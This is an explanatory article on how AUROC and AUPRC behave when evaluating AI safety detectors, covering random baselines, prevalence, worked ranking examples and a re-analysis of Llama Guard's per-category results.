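# AUPRC and AUROC in the evaluation of safety detectors: random baselines, prevalence and comparison across datasets

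## What AUROC and AUPRC measure, and what a random detector scores

A safety detector is a program that scores the inputs or outputs of an AI system. These items may be prompts typed into a chatbot, statements made by a language model, or logs of the software tools an AI agent calls during a task. A higher score means the item is more likely to be harmful, whether the harm is a dangerous request, a false statement or an agent that has begun to follow an attacker's instructions. Positives are the items the detector should find, and negatives are all the others. The prevalence, written π, is the share of items that are positives.

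A detector gives each item a score and flags the items that score above a threshold, which whoever runs the detector has to choose. A lower threshold catches more positives and usually raises more false alarms. Researchers often want to compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, so they report a number that covers all possible thresholds. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and name two such numbers as the common summaries: the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

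AUROC and AUPRC values can't be read on the same scale, even though both lie between 0 and 1 and higher is better on both. A detector that assigns its scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on any test set, but its expected AUPRC is roughly the prevalence π, which differs from one test set to the next. An example with ten items shows why.

### Ten prompts in order of score

Suppose a test set has ten prompts, three harmful and seven harmless, so π = 0.30. The table lists them from the highest detector score to the lowest. In each row, the last three columns give the rates when the detector flags that prompt and every prompt above it.

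| Rank | Score | Class | TPR (recall) | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | positive | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.91 | negative | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | positive | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.70 | negative | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.64 | negative | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.52 | positive | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.40 | negative | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.31 | negative | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
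| 9 | 0.15 | negative | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.06 | negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Set the threshold at 0.80. The detector flags three prompts, two of them harmful.

- The true-positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of positives that score above the threshold: 2 of 3, or 0.67.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that score above the threshold: 1 of 7, or 0.14.
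- Precision is the share of flagged items that are positives: 2 of 3, or 0.67. The match with recall is an accident of these numbers, since recall divides by the positives and precision divides by the flagged items.

Lowering the threshold to 0.50 makes the detector flag six prompts, including all three positives, so the TPR rises to 1. The other three flagged prompts are among the seven negatives, so the FPR is 0.43 and precision is 3 of 6, or 0.50. The detector's operating point is its TPR and FPR at the one threshold used in practice.

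TPR is computed only over positives and FPR only over negatives. Precision's denominator includes examples from both classes, so precision depends on prevalence.

### The two curves and their areas

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The curve starts at the lower left corner, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the upper right corner, where it flags everything. AUROC is the area under this curve.

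That area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative, so anyone can compute it by counting pairs. Three positives and seven negatives make 21 pairs. The positive at rank 1 outscores all seven negatives, the positive at rank 3 outscores six of them, and the positive at rank 6 outscores four. The detector orders 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.81. (A tied pair would count as one half.)

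A third way to get the same number will be useful later. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that

AUROC = 1 − (mean FPR at the positives' scores).

To apply it, we place the threshold at each positive's score in turn and read off the FPR, which gives 0, 1/7 and 3/7 for the table. Their mean is 4/21, or 0.19, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.81 again. The two calculations agree because the FPR at a positive's score is the fraction of negatives ranked above it, so one minus the FPR is the fraction ranked below it. Averaging that fraction over the positives gives the share of correctly ordered pairs.

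The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. It comes from information retrieval, where precision is the fraction of returned documents that are relevant. AUPRC is the area under this curve, and the usual estimate of it is average precision (AP), the mean of the precisions at each positive's rank. In the example the three precisions are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so AP = 0.72. Negatives affect AP indirectly, because each negative ranked above a positive lowers the precision at that positive's rank.

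*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out that the precision-recall curve ends at recall 1 and precision π for every detector. A detector that flags everything finds every positive, and its precision equals the share of positives in the test set. The last row of the table shows this value, 0.30. The other end of the curve has no fixed precision, because precision is zero divided by zero when the detector flags nothing.

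AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.81 and the average precision at 0.72.

### How precision depends on prevalence

Precision is a conditional probability: the chance that an item is positive, given that the detector flagged it. TPR is the same statement turned round, the chance that the detector flags an item, given that the item is positive. Bayes' rule connects the two:

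P(positive | flagged) = P(flagged | positive) · P(positive) / P(flagged)

On the right-hand side, P(flagged | positive) is the TPR and P(positive) is π. The flagged items come from both classes. Positives contribute π·TPR of all items and negatives contribute (1−π)·FPR, and P(flagged) is the sum of these. Hence

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR).

For the ten prompts at a threshold of 0.80, π·TPR is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 and (1−π)·FPR is 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1. Precision is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 0.67, which matches the table.

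The same relation is easier to reason with as a ratio of true alarms to false ones:

true alarms / false alarms = (π / (1−π)) × (TPR / FPR)

The factor π / (1−π) depends only on the test set, while TPR / FPR depends on the detector and its threshold. Precision can therefore drop sharply when positives become scarce, even if the detector's TPR and FPR stay the same. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 items, a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. Precision is 0.6 with ten positives and ten negatives, but 0.33 with five positives and fifteen negatives.

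The effect is severe at very low prevalence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that prevalence, the formula gives a test with a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.01 a precision of about 0.01, or roughly a hundred healthy people flagged for each sick one.

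### Random scores and perfect scores

A random detector's scores are unrelated to class. Apart from sampling noise, a threshold that flags 20% of all items will flag 20% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. The same is true of any other threshold, so TPR always equals FPR.

A random detector's ROC curve is therefore a straight diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right, with half the square below it, so AUROC is 0.5. Pair counting gives the same answer because, when scores are random, the positive in a positive-negative pair has a 50% chance of scoring higher.

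For the precision-recall curve, write r for the common value of TPR and FPR and put it into the formula:

precision = π·r / (π·r + (1−π)·r) = π

The r cancels, so precision equals π at every level of recall. The precision-recall curve is a horizontal line at height π, and the area under it is π. The random baselines are therefore 0.5 for AUROC and π for AUPRC. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013) derive both for diagnostic tests in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe the AUROC baseline as fixed and the AUPRC baseline as moving. Random scores give an AUPRC of 0.5 when the classes are equal in size, and 0.09 when there are ten negatives for each positive.

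*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a simulation that agrees with the derivation. The simulation ran 2,000 random scorers on a test set of agent logs and reweighted the results to imitate attack rates of 1%, 2% and 10%. The AUROC was 0.500, and the mean AUPRC was 0.011, 0.022 and 0.102 respectively. The AUPRC values are slightly above π because a random ranking of a finite test set has an expected average precision a little higher than the prevalence. This excess shrinks as the test set grows.

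A perfect detector ranks every positive above every negative. At each positive's score, the FPR is 0 and the precision is 1, so AUROC and AUPRC are both 1 at any prevalence. The useful range of AUROC is therefore 0.5 to 1 on every test set, while AUPRC has a useful range of π to 1, whose lower end changes with prevalence.

This is why an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.30 is no better than random on a test set with π = 0.30, but it is thirty times the random baseline on one with π = 0.01. Dividing AUPRC by prevalence gives the lift, which is 1 in the first case and 30 in the second. Even a detector with a lift of 30 may produce too many false alarms for the person who reads its alerts. An average precision of 0.30 means that if the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn, an average of 70% of the flagged items are false alarms.

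### Changing only the class shares

AUROC does not depend on the prevalence π. It equals 1 minus the mean FPR when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. Each FPR is a fraction of the negatives alone, so adding more negatives of the same kind does not change it.

The ten prompts show this too. Replacing each negative with ten identical copies leaves the detector unchanged but gives a list of 3 positives and 70 negatives, which lowers the prevalence from 0.30 to 0.04. The AUROC remains 0.81 because the share of negatives ranked above each positive stays the same. For the positive originally in third place, that share was 1 of 7 and is now 10 of 70. However, the precisions at the three positives fall from 1, 0.67 and 0.50 to 1, 0.17 and 0.09, and average precision drops from 0.72 to 0.42.

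Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, did the same with 100 positives and 100 negatives, repeating each negative 99 times to lower the prevalence from 0.5 to 0.01. AUROC was 0.866 on both versions, but average precision fell from 0.884 on the balanced version to 0.354 on the imbalanced one.

AUROC stays the same when prevalence changes, provided the items within each class stay the same in kind. Test builders often add hard negatives, which are harmless items that resemble positives, such as a chemistry student's question about explosives. These tend to score higher than ordinary negatives, which raises the FPR at thresholds set at the positives' scores and lowers AUROC. Two test sets with equal prevalence can therefore give different AUROCs for the same detector.

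*Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) notes that writers often count the ROC curve's independence from π as an advantage, but that it can be a disadvantage depending on how people intend to use the ranking. Someone who only wants to know how well a detector separates two kinds of item doesn't need π, but someone staffing a review team does, because even a modest FPR is costly when harmless inputs dominate, as Tehabsim and colleagues observe.

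### Why test sets hold so many positives

Most inputs in real traffic are harmless. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Broader categories are more common. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that an automatic moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages as toxic in its collection of real chatbot conversations, compared with 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two similar collections. These toxicity percentages are based on the tool's flags, so the true shares may differ somewhat.

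Test sets have a much higher share of positives than this, mostly for practical reasons. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a team would have to label about a million random messages to collect 500 positives, so researchers search for positives or write their own. Searching changes the class shares a great deal. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of picking production samples to label for training a moderation detector at OpenAI. Undesired content made up 3.4% of the samples drawn at random, and about 40% of those picked by using the current version of the detector to find likely or uncertain cases.

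Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In the test sets with both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. They expect successful hijacks to be a small share of real sessions. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.16 on the test set with the lowest share and about 0.86 on the one with the highest, a value that many readers would take as a sign of a good detector.

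## How AUPRC can fall below prevalence while AUROC is 0.5

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC of about the prevalence, π. But a detector with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 can have an AUPRC several times π, or somewhat below it. The examples that follow are three invented detectors that score the same 1,000 items, 100 positives and 900 negatives, so π and the random baseline for AUPRC are both 0.10.

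### Detector A: negatives at both ends

Detector A gives both its 180 highest and its 180 lowest scores to negatives. All 100 positives lie between these two blocks, spread evenly among the other 540 negatives. A prompt detector that reacts mainly to alarming words could behave like this. Crime fiction and news about bombings would score highest, recipes would score lowest, and politely worded attacks would fall in between, among the other harmless prompts.

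To catch a share r of the positives, the threshold has to let through the 20% of negatives at the top and then a share r of the 60% in the middle. Hence

FPR = 0.2 + 0.6r.

The table follows detector A down its ranking.

| Recall | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 234 | 0.26 | 0.041 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 315 | 0.35 | 0.074 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 450 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
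| 0.75 | 75 | 585 | 0.65 | 0.114 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 720 | 0.80 | 0.122 |

The FPR rises linearly from 0.2 to 0.8, so its mean is 0.5. The AUROC is 1 minus that mean, so it is also 0.5.

For AUPRC, put the FPR into the formula for precision:

precision = 0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9(0.2 + 0.6r)) = r / (1.8 + 6.4r)

The area under this curve between recall 0 and recall 1 is

AUPRC = (1/6.4) × [1 − (1.8/6.4) × ln(8.2/1.8)] = 0.0896,

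which is about 10% below the baseline. The last column of the table shows where the loss comes from. Precision starts at zero, a full 0.10 below the baseline, and never gets more than 0.022 above it.

Detector A's ROC curve has three straight pieces. It runs along the bottom of the plot from the lower left corner to an FPR of 0.2, because the first 180 flagged items include no positives. It then climbs to the top edge at an FPR of 0.8 and follows that edge to the upper right corner. The curve crosses the diagonal at the centre of the plot, lying below it to the left and above it to the right. The areas between the curve and the diagonal are equal on the two sides, so the AUROC is 0.5.

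TPR equals FPR at the crossing point, and *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors* calls a threshold there uninformative. The third row of the table shows this point, where precision is exactly 0.10.

Radiologists call the dip below the diagonal a "hook". In *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022) describe ROC curves with hooks that cross the chance line as improper. A proper curve comes from a score that rises whenever the item becomes more likely to be positive, and it never crosses the diagonal. Their examples use bell-shaped score distributions. When the negatives' scores are four times as spread out as the positives', the hook appears in the lower left corner, as it does for detector A. If both distributions also have the same centre, the AUROC is 0.5 and, at π = 0.10, the AUPRC is about 0.091. The blocks in detector A therefore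 only simplify the arithmetic, since a smooth set of scores produces nearly the same shortfall.

Hillis and colleagues cite earlier work that found no hooks in curves fitted to reliable radiology data, and they take this as strong evidence that the true curves have none. That is reassuring for people reading medical images, but it is little reason to expect the same of a safety detector that meets a new kind of attack, or harmless prompts written to look like attacks, because a higher score may then no longer mean a higher chance of harm.

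A precision-recall curve that rises from left to right is the other sign of this kind of ranking. Chen, Deane and Reinert (2008), in *Predicting and Validating Protein Interactions Using Network Structure*, use the term "perverse retrieval" for a ranking that puts the negatives first. One of their scores came close to this. They were predicting which yeast proteins bind to each other, and a score built from bacterial data had an AUROC of 0.492. A control with shuffled protein labels had an AUROC of 0.467 but a better precision-recall curve.

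### Why errors at the top cost more

McDermott and colleagues' Theorem 1 puts the two metrics in matching form. Its first half is the formula for AUROC as 1 minus the mean FPR. Its second half is

AUPRC = 1 − (1−π) × mean of (FPR / share flagged),

where the mean again runs over thresholds set at the positives' scores. The share flagged is the fraction of all items, positive or negative, that score above the threshold. McDermott and colleagues call it the firing rate.

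AUPRC is the mean precision when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. Precision is 1 minus the share of flagged items that are negatives, and by Bayes' rule that share equals (1−π) × FPR / (share of all items flagged). Averaging precision over these thresholds gives the theorem.

For a random detector, the FPR equals the share flagged, so the ratio of FPR to share flagged is 1 at every threshold and AUPRC = 1 − (1−π) = π. AUPRC is below prevalence when this ratio averages more than 1 over the positives. For detector A, the ratio is 0.2/0.18 = 1.11 at the highest-scoring positive, 1 at the middle one and 0.8/0.82 = 0.98 at the last. Its mean over all positives is 1.0115, which again gives an AUPRC of 1 − 0.9 × 1.0115 = 0.0896.

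The cause is easier to see after subtracting each metric's random baseline:

AUROC − 0.5 = mean of (TPR − FPR)

AUPRC − π = π(1−π) × mean of ((TPR − FPR) / share flagged)

TPR − FPR is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. For detector A, it is −0.2 at the first positive and +0.2 at the last, and the values in between are also symmetrical, so they cancel in the first formula. They don't cancel in the second formula, because it divides each value by the fraction of items flagged at that point, which is 0.18 at the first positive and 0.82 at the last. The −0.2 at the top of the ranking therefore counts about four and a half times as much as the +0.2 at the bottom.

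Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2020) reach a more general version of this result in *Is the new model better?*, while comparing old and new models of medical risk. They write the change in each metric as a weighted average of the same quantity, the change in how well the scores separate the classes at each positive's rank. The weights are all equal for AUROC but grow towards the top of the ranking for AUPRC. When the old model is a random detector, the AUPRC weight reduces to π(1−π) / share flagged, the factor in the second formula above.

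The relative size of detector A's shortfall depends mainly on how the detector orders the items and very little on prevalence. Its lift is 0.91 at π = 0.5, and 0.90 at both π = 0.10 and π = 0.01.

### Detector B: positives at both ends

Detector B swaps the roles of the positives and negatives. It ranks 20 of the 100 positives above all 900 negatives and 20 below them, and spreads the other 60 evenly among them.

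The FPR is 0 for the first 20% of the positives, rises from 0 to 1 over the next 60%, and is 1 for the last 20%. Its mean is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, so detector B also has an AUROC of 0.5.

Its AUPRC is the sum of three areas:

- The first 20 positives have a precision of 1, which contributes 0.200.
- Over the middle 60, precision is r / (16r − 3). It falls steeply from 1 to 0.08 and contributes 0.083.
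- Over the last 20, precision is r / (r + 9). It creeps back up to 0.10 and contributes 0.018.

The total AUPRC is 0.301, three times the random baseline. Two thirds of it comes from the 20 positives at the top of the ranking. The 20 at the bottom lower AUROC as much as the top 20 raise it, but they barely affect AUPRC, since even a random detector has a precision of only 0.10 that far down the ranking.

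A ranking with half the positives at the very top and half at the very bottom would still have an AUROC of 0.5, but its AUPRC would be 0.54. AUPRC can rise much further above the baseline than it can fall below it.

### Detector C: better than random on one metric only

Detector C keeps the 180 negatives at the top but moves more of the others to the bottom. After the top block come the 100 positives mixed evenly with 450 negatives, and then the last 270 negatives. Its FPR is 0.2 + 0.5r, with a mean of 0.45, so its AUROC is 0.55. The precision is r / (1.8 + 5.5r), and

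AUPRC = (1/5.5) × [1 − (1.8/5.5) × ln(7.3/1.8)] = 0.0985.

Detector C looks slightly better than random by AUROC alone but worse than random by AUPRC alone.

| Detector | Ranking, from highest score to lowest | AUROC | AUPRC | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 positives and 900 negatives mixed | 0.50 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| A | 180 negatives; 100 positives and 540 negatives mixed; 180 negatives | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
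| B | 20 positives; 60 positives and 900 negatives mixed; 20 positives | 0.50 | 0.301 | 3.01 |
| C | 180 negatives; 100 positives and 450 negatives mixed; 270 negatives | 0.55 | 0.0985 | 0.985 |

Which detector is better depends on how it will be used. A review team that can read only 20 alerts would find 20 positives with detector B and none with detector A or C. But a team that must not miss a single positive could discard the 270 items that detector C ranks lowest, and could discard nothing with detector B, because it ranks a positive last.

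AUPRC and AUROC also disagree in real data, usually far from the random baseline. Yuan, Su and Zhu (2015), in *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests*, compared blood proteins as markers of late-stage prostate cancer, and repeated each healthy person in the sample 100 times to lower the prevalence to about 1%. One protein then had an AUROC of 0.857 and an average precision of 0.062. Another had a lower AUROC, 0.783, but an average precision of 0.571, about nine times as high. They explain the difference by noting that average precision gives extra weight to positives ranked near the top.

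Zhou and colleagues give a case where AUROC and average precision favoured different models. Two models predicted ovarian failure in 875 survivors of childhood cancer, 50 of whom developed it. The first used the radiation dose prescribed to the body region and had an AUROC of 0.96 and an average precision of 0.46. The second instead used an estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries, which costs more to obtain, and had an AUROC of 0.94 and an average precision of 0.68. The difference in average precision comes from the top of the ranking, where the second model put 37 patients in its high-risk group, 30 of whom had ovarian failure, while the first put 13 there, six of whom did.

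The same researchers also calculated what happens when a second marker is added to a risk model that is slightly wrong, as most are. Across 3,200 combinations of settings, the second marker lowered AUROC in 29 and average precision in 389. In one combination with π = 0.01, AUROC rose by about 0.06 while average precision fell by 0.072, because the new model separated the classes better among low-risk people and worse among high-risk people. In another combination, AUROC rose by the same amount and average precision rose by 0.33. A change in AUROC alone is therefore weak evidence of what changed at the top of the ranking.

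### How far below prevalence AUPRC can go

Detector A is nearly the worst case for its AUROC. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives a lower limit on AUPRC once AUROC and prevalence are known. Apply it to precision, which is πr / share flagged, and to the share flagged itself:

mean precision × mean share flagged ≥ (mean of √(πr))²

The mean precision is the AUPRC. The mean of √r over all recalls is 2/3, so the right-hand side is 4π/9. The mean share flagged is π/2 + (1−π)(1 − AUROC), because recall averages 1/2 and the FPR averages 1 − AUROC. In a large test set, then,

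AUPRC ≥ (4π/9) / (π/2 + (1−π)(1 − AUROC)).

At an AUROC of 0.5, the denominator is 1/2 and the lower limit on AUPRC is 8π/9, so a detector's AUPRC can be at most one ninth below the random baseline. At π = 0.10 the limit is 0.0889, and detector A's AUPRC is 0.0896.

Readers can also use the inequality to check published numbers. At π = 0.10, AUPRC can be below prevalence only if AUROC is below about 0.56. If a paper reports an AUROC of 0.65 and an AUPRC of 0.08 on the same large test set with 10% positives, it contains a mistake. Perhaps the two calculations treated different classes as positive, or used different items.

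A lower AUROC allows a lower AUPRC, but even the worst possible ranking has an AUPRC above zero. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) proves this by counting false positives. In a test set with 100 positives and 200 negatives, a recall of 0.6 means 60 true positives. A precision of 0.2 would then require 240 false positives, but there are only 200 negatives. The lowest possible precision at that recall is 60/260, or 0.23, when all 200 negatives are flagged.

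In general the FPR cannot exceed 1, so at recall r

precision ≥ πr / (πr + 1 − π).

A fully reversed detector, which ranks every negative above every positive, has exactly this precision at each recall. The area under the curve is the lowest possible AUPRC:

minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1−π) × ln(1−π) / π

| Prevalence | Random AUPRC | Lowest possible AUPRC | Lowest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
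| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.307 | 0.61 |

A fully reversed detector has an AUROC of 0, the worst possible value, but at low prevalence its AUPRC is still about half the random baseline of π. It flags all the negatives, which are almost the whole test set, before it reaches the first positive. From then on, the number of flagged items hardly changes while the number of positives among them grows steadily, so precision rises almost linearly from 0 to π and averages about π/2.

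Boyd and colleagues describe this minimum as area that any algorithm gets "for free". It grows with prevalence. Increasing π from 0.01 to 0.5, for instance by discarding most of the negatives, raises the minimum by about 0.3 with no change to the detector.

At low prevalence, very large ranking errors produce very small differences in AUPRC. With π = 0.02, AUPRC falls only from 0.020 for a random ranking to 0.010 for a fully reversed one. If a detector ranks three quarters of the negatives above every positive and the rest below, its AUROC of 0.25 clearly shows that something is wrong, but its AUPRC is 0.013. In a results table where other detectors score 0.40 or 0.60, a reader would probably take 0.013 and 0.020 for the same kind of failure, even though the detector with 0.013 has learned something about the classes and ranks them in the wrong direction.

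A paper that reports an AUPRC near or below prevalence should also report the lift (AUPRC divided by prevalence) and the AUROC. Lifts of 0.9 and 0.5 are easy to tell apart, and the AUROC shows whether the ranking is reversed overall or wrong mainly at the top.

### What to inspect when AUPRC is below prevalence

In a small test set, chance alone can push AUPRC below prevalence. Some published safety detectors had an AUPRC below prevalence on large test sets, where the shortfall needs another explanation.

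A reversed sign is the easiest cause to test. Many scores are designed to be lower for positive examples, such as the probability that a prompt is safe, and forgetting to negate one reverses the ranking. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists this among common mistakes in medical papers, along with marking the wrong class as positive. It cites a comparison of methods for reading electrocardiograms in which five of eleven AUROCs were below 0.5. For some of those methods, a smaller value indicated the condition, and the curves moved above the diagonal once He and colleagues changed the direction of the test.

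Negating the scores of any detector turns its AUROC into 1 − AUROC. AUPRC has no such rule. For the fully reversed detector at π = 0.10, negation raises AUPRC from 0.052 to 1. For detector C it lowers AUPRC from 0.0985 to 0.083. Detector A has the same AUPRC either way, because its ranking has the same pattern from both ends. If negation leaves AUPRC below prevalence, the sign is not the whole problem. (An evaluator should settle the direction from the meaning of the score, or on separate data. Choosing whichever sign gives the higher number on the test set makes even random scores look slightly better than random.)

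The first part of each curve shows whether negatives fill the top of the ranking. If they do, the ROC curve starts flat along the bottom, and the precision-recall curve starts near zero and rises. He and colleagues warn against comparing methods by AUROC alone when their ROC curves cross. In one of their examples, two methods share an AUROC of 0.74, but one is better at low FPRs and the other at high FPRs. A detector that must run with few false alarms operates only at low FPRs, at the left edge of the ROC plot.

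The first points of a precision-recall curve are noisy, so it helps to check how likely they are by chance. With 100 positives among 1,000 items, a random detector has about a 35% chance of putting no positive in its top 10, so that result alone doesn't show that a detector is worse than random. The chance of a random detector putting no positive in its top 180, as detector A does, is less than one in a hundred million.

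The evaluator should then read the highest-scoring negatives. They may share a feature that raises the detector's scores even though the content is harmless, such as violent vocabulary, an unusual language or great length. If they all come from one source, such as a batch of hard negatives, the evaluator can exclude that source and see whether the shortfall disappears. If they turn out to be harmful, the labels are wrong, and correcting them may raise the AUPRC without any change to the detector.

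Reading them can also show that the scores are more useful than either metric indicates. In detector A's ranking, 100 of the middle 640 items (15.6%) are positives, and none of the items at either end are. Moving the top 180 items to the bottom would raise AUROC from 0.50 to 0.70 and AUPRC from 0.090 to 0.156, with no new information about any item. The evaluator would have to find that rule on one set of items and confirm it on another, because one can improve almost any ranking by rearranging it after seeing the labels.

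## Published detectors that scored below the random baseline

Like detector A, some published detectors have scored below the random baseline, but readers can easily miss this when a paper doesn't print the baseline beside the AUPRC. Of two papers from 2023, one left the baselines out of its table of AUPRCs and the other printed them as the first row. Newer systems have since overtaken most of those tested, so these results are weak evidence of what detectors can do now.

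### Llama Guard's results by harm category

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that Meta made by fine-tuning a language model to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The paper compares it with two existing services, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google Jigsaw's Perspective, which was built to score abusive comments. One of its tables reports AUPRC separately for six kinds of harm but gives no random baselines.

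A reader can work the baselines out from the class counts. The dataset has 13,997 prompts, each with a response written by a Llama model. Meta's red team, whose usual job is to probe models for weaknesses, marked every prompt and every response as safe or as belonging to one of the six harm categories. Among the responses, 581 concerned regulated substances, such as help with making illegal drugs, and 6,550 were safe. To score the two services on a category, Inan and colleagues discarded the items from the other five categories and kept only the safe items as negatives. The random baseline for responses about regulated substances is then

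581 / (581 + 6,550) = 0.081.

OpenAI's service had an AUPRC of 0.067 and Perspective had 0.096. On these figures, OpenAI's service ranked the responses worse than random scores would have. (Inan and colleagues don't make this comparison. It is arithmetic on their published counts.)

The same division gives a baseline for every category. The table shows each service's AUPRC, with the lift in brackets.

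| Category | Prompts: baseline | OpenAI | Perspective | Responses: baseline | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.195 | 0.666 (3.4) | 0.578 (3.0) | 0.226 | 0.725 (3.2) | 0.558 (2.5) |
| Sexual content | 0.038 | 0.231 (6.1) | 0.243 (6.4) | 0.050 | 0.258 (5.1) | 0.161 (3.2) |
| Criminal planning | 0.351 | 0.596 (1.7) | 0.534 (1.5) | 0.396 | 0.625 (1.6) | 0.501 (1.3) |
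| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.022 | 0.035 (1.6) | 0.054 (2.4) | 0.033 | 0.060 (1.8) | 0.048 (1.5) |
| Regulated substances | 0.073 | 0.085 (1.2) | 0.110 (1.5) | 0.081 | 0.067 (0.8) | 0.096 (1.2) |
| Self-harm | 0.012 | 0.417 (34) | 0.107 (8.8) | 0.014 | 0.666 (46) | 0.093 (6.4) |

Only one of the 24 values is below its baseline, and the evidence for that one is suggestive but not firm. Inan and colleagues put a random quarter of the data in the test set, which would therefore contain about 145 responses about regulated substances. They report neither the exact test counts nor confidence intervals. Depending on the split, the true baseline in the test set could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.09. Allowing for that and for noise in the ranking, a random detector would score 0.067 or lower in a few per cent of splits at most. But the lowest of 24 lifts, picked because it is the lowest, can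 be expected to look somewhat worse than it really is. Perspective's 0.096 is close enough to the baseline that chance could explain the difference.

The paper gives no AUROC for this category either, but the lower limit on AUPRC from the previous section constrains it. At a prevalence of 0.081, a detector with an AUROC of 0.5 can't have an AUPRC below about 0.072. If the test set has the same class shares as the full dataset, an AUPRC of 0.067 means the AUROC was below about 0.46. The service would then have ranked most positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, in addition to any errors among the highest-scored examples.

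Whether the two services fall below the baseline depends on which items count as negatives. If items from the other five categories had counted too, the baseline would be 581/13,997, or 0.042, and both services would be above it. Inan and colleagues say that they used only benign negatives for services tested on someone else's categories, because such a service has no score that corresponds to, say, "regulated substances". Dividing by the whole dataset would therefore give the wrong baseline and make OpenAI's service appear to do 1.6 times as well as random.

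A result close to random is unsurprising here because neither OpenAI's service nor Perspective had a category for drugs. OpenAI's eleven categories covered hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and Perspective scored things like insults, threats and profanity. A result below random requires safe responses that score higher than the drug-related ones. The dataset may well contain such responses, since its prompts come from data that Anthropic collected on the harmlessness of AI assistants, and some of the responses are refusals. A refusal that names the violent act it declines to help with is safe, but its violent words could give it a higher score than calm instructions for making a drug. Inan and colleagues don't publish the individual scores, so this explanation remains a guess.

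### The order of the categories changes

OpenAI's service scored an AUPRC of 0.666 on both prompts about violence and hate and responses about self-harm. That is 3.4 times the random baseline for the prompts and 46 times the baseline for the responses. Without the baselines, a reader would think the service handled the two equally well.

On prompts, the same service had an AUPRC of 0.596 for criminal planning and 0.231 for sexual content. These figures alone don't establish which category it detected better, because criminal planning is by far the largest category and random scores would already get 0.351 on it. The lift is 1.7 for criminal planning and 6.1 for sexual content. The higher lift doesn't prove that the service was better at sexual content, because lift can't exceed 1/π, which is 2.8 for criminal planning and 27 for sexual content.

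OpenAI's service had the lowest AUPRC in the table, 0.035, on prompts about guns and illegal weapons, but this is above the random baseline for that category. Its score of 0.067 on responses about regulated substances is a worse result because it is below the baseline for that category.

Llama Guard's AUPRCs appear in the same rows of the original table but have different baselines. Llama Guard takes a description of the harm as part of its input, so Inan and colleagues could test it on one category at a time, counting every other item as a negative, harmful or not. For responses about regulated substances, it scored 0.922 against a baseline of 0.042. For the services' scores in that row, they left out harmful items from other categories. This made the baseline almost twice as high and the test easier, since a violent threat is easier to mistake for a drug recipe than a harmless question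 is. Inan and colleagues warn that leaving out such hard negatives can produce "optimistic results". The mismatch favours the services, so it can't explain Llama Guard's lead. Llama Guard probably led because it had trained on the other three quarters of the same dataset, with the same definitions of harm.

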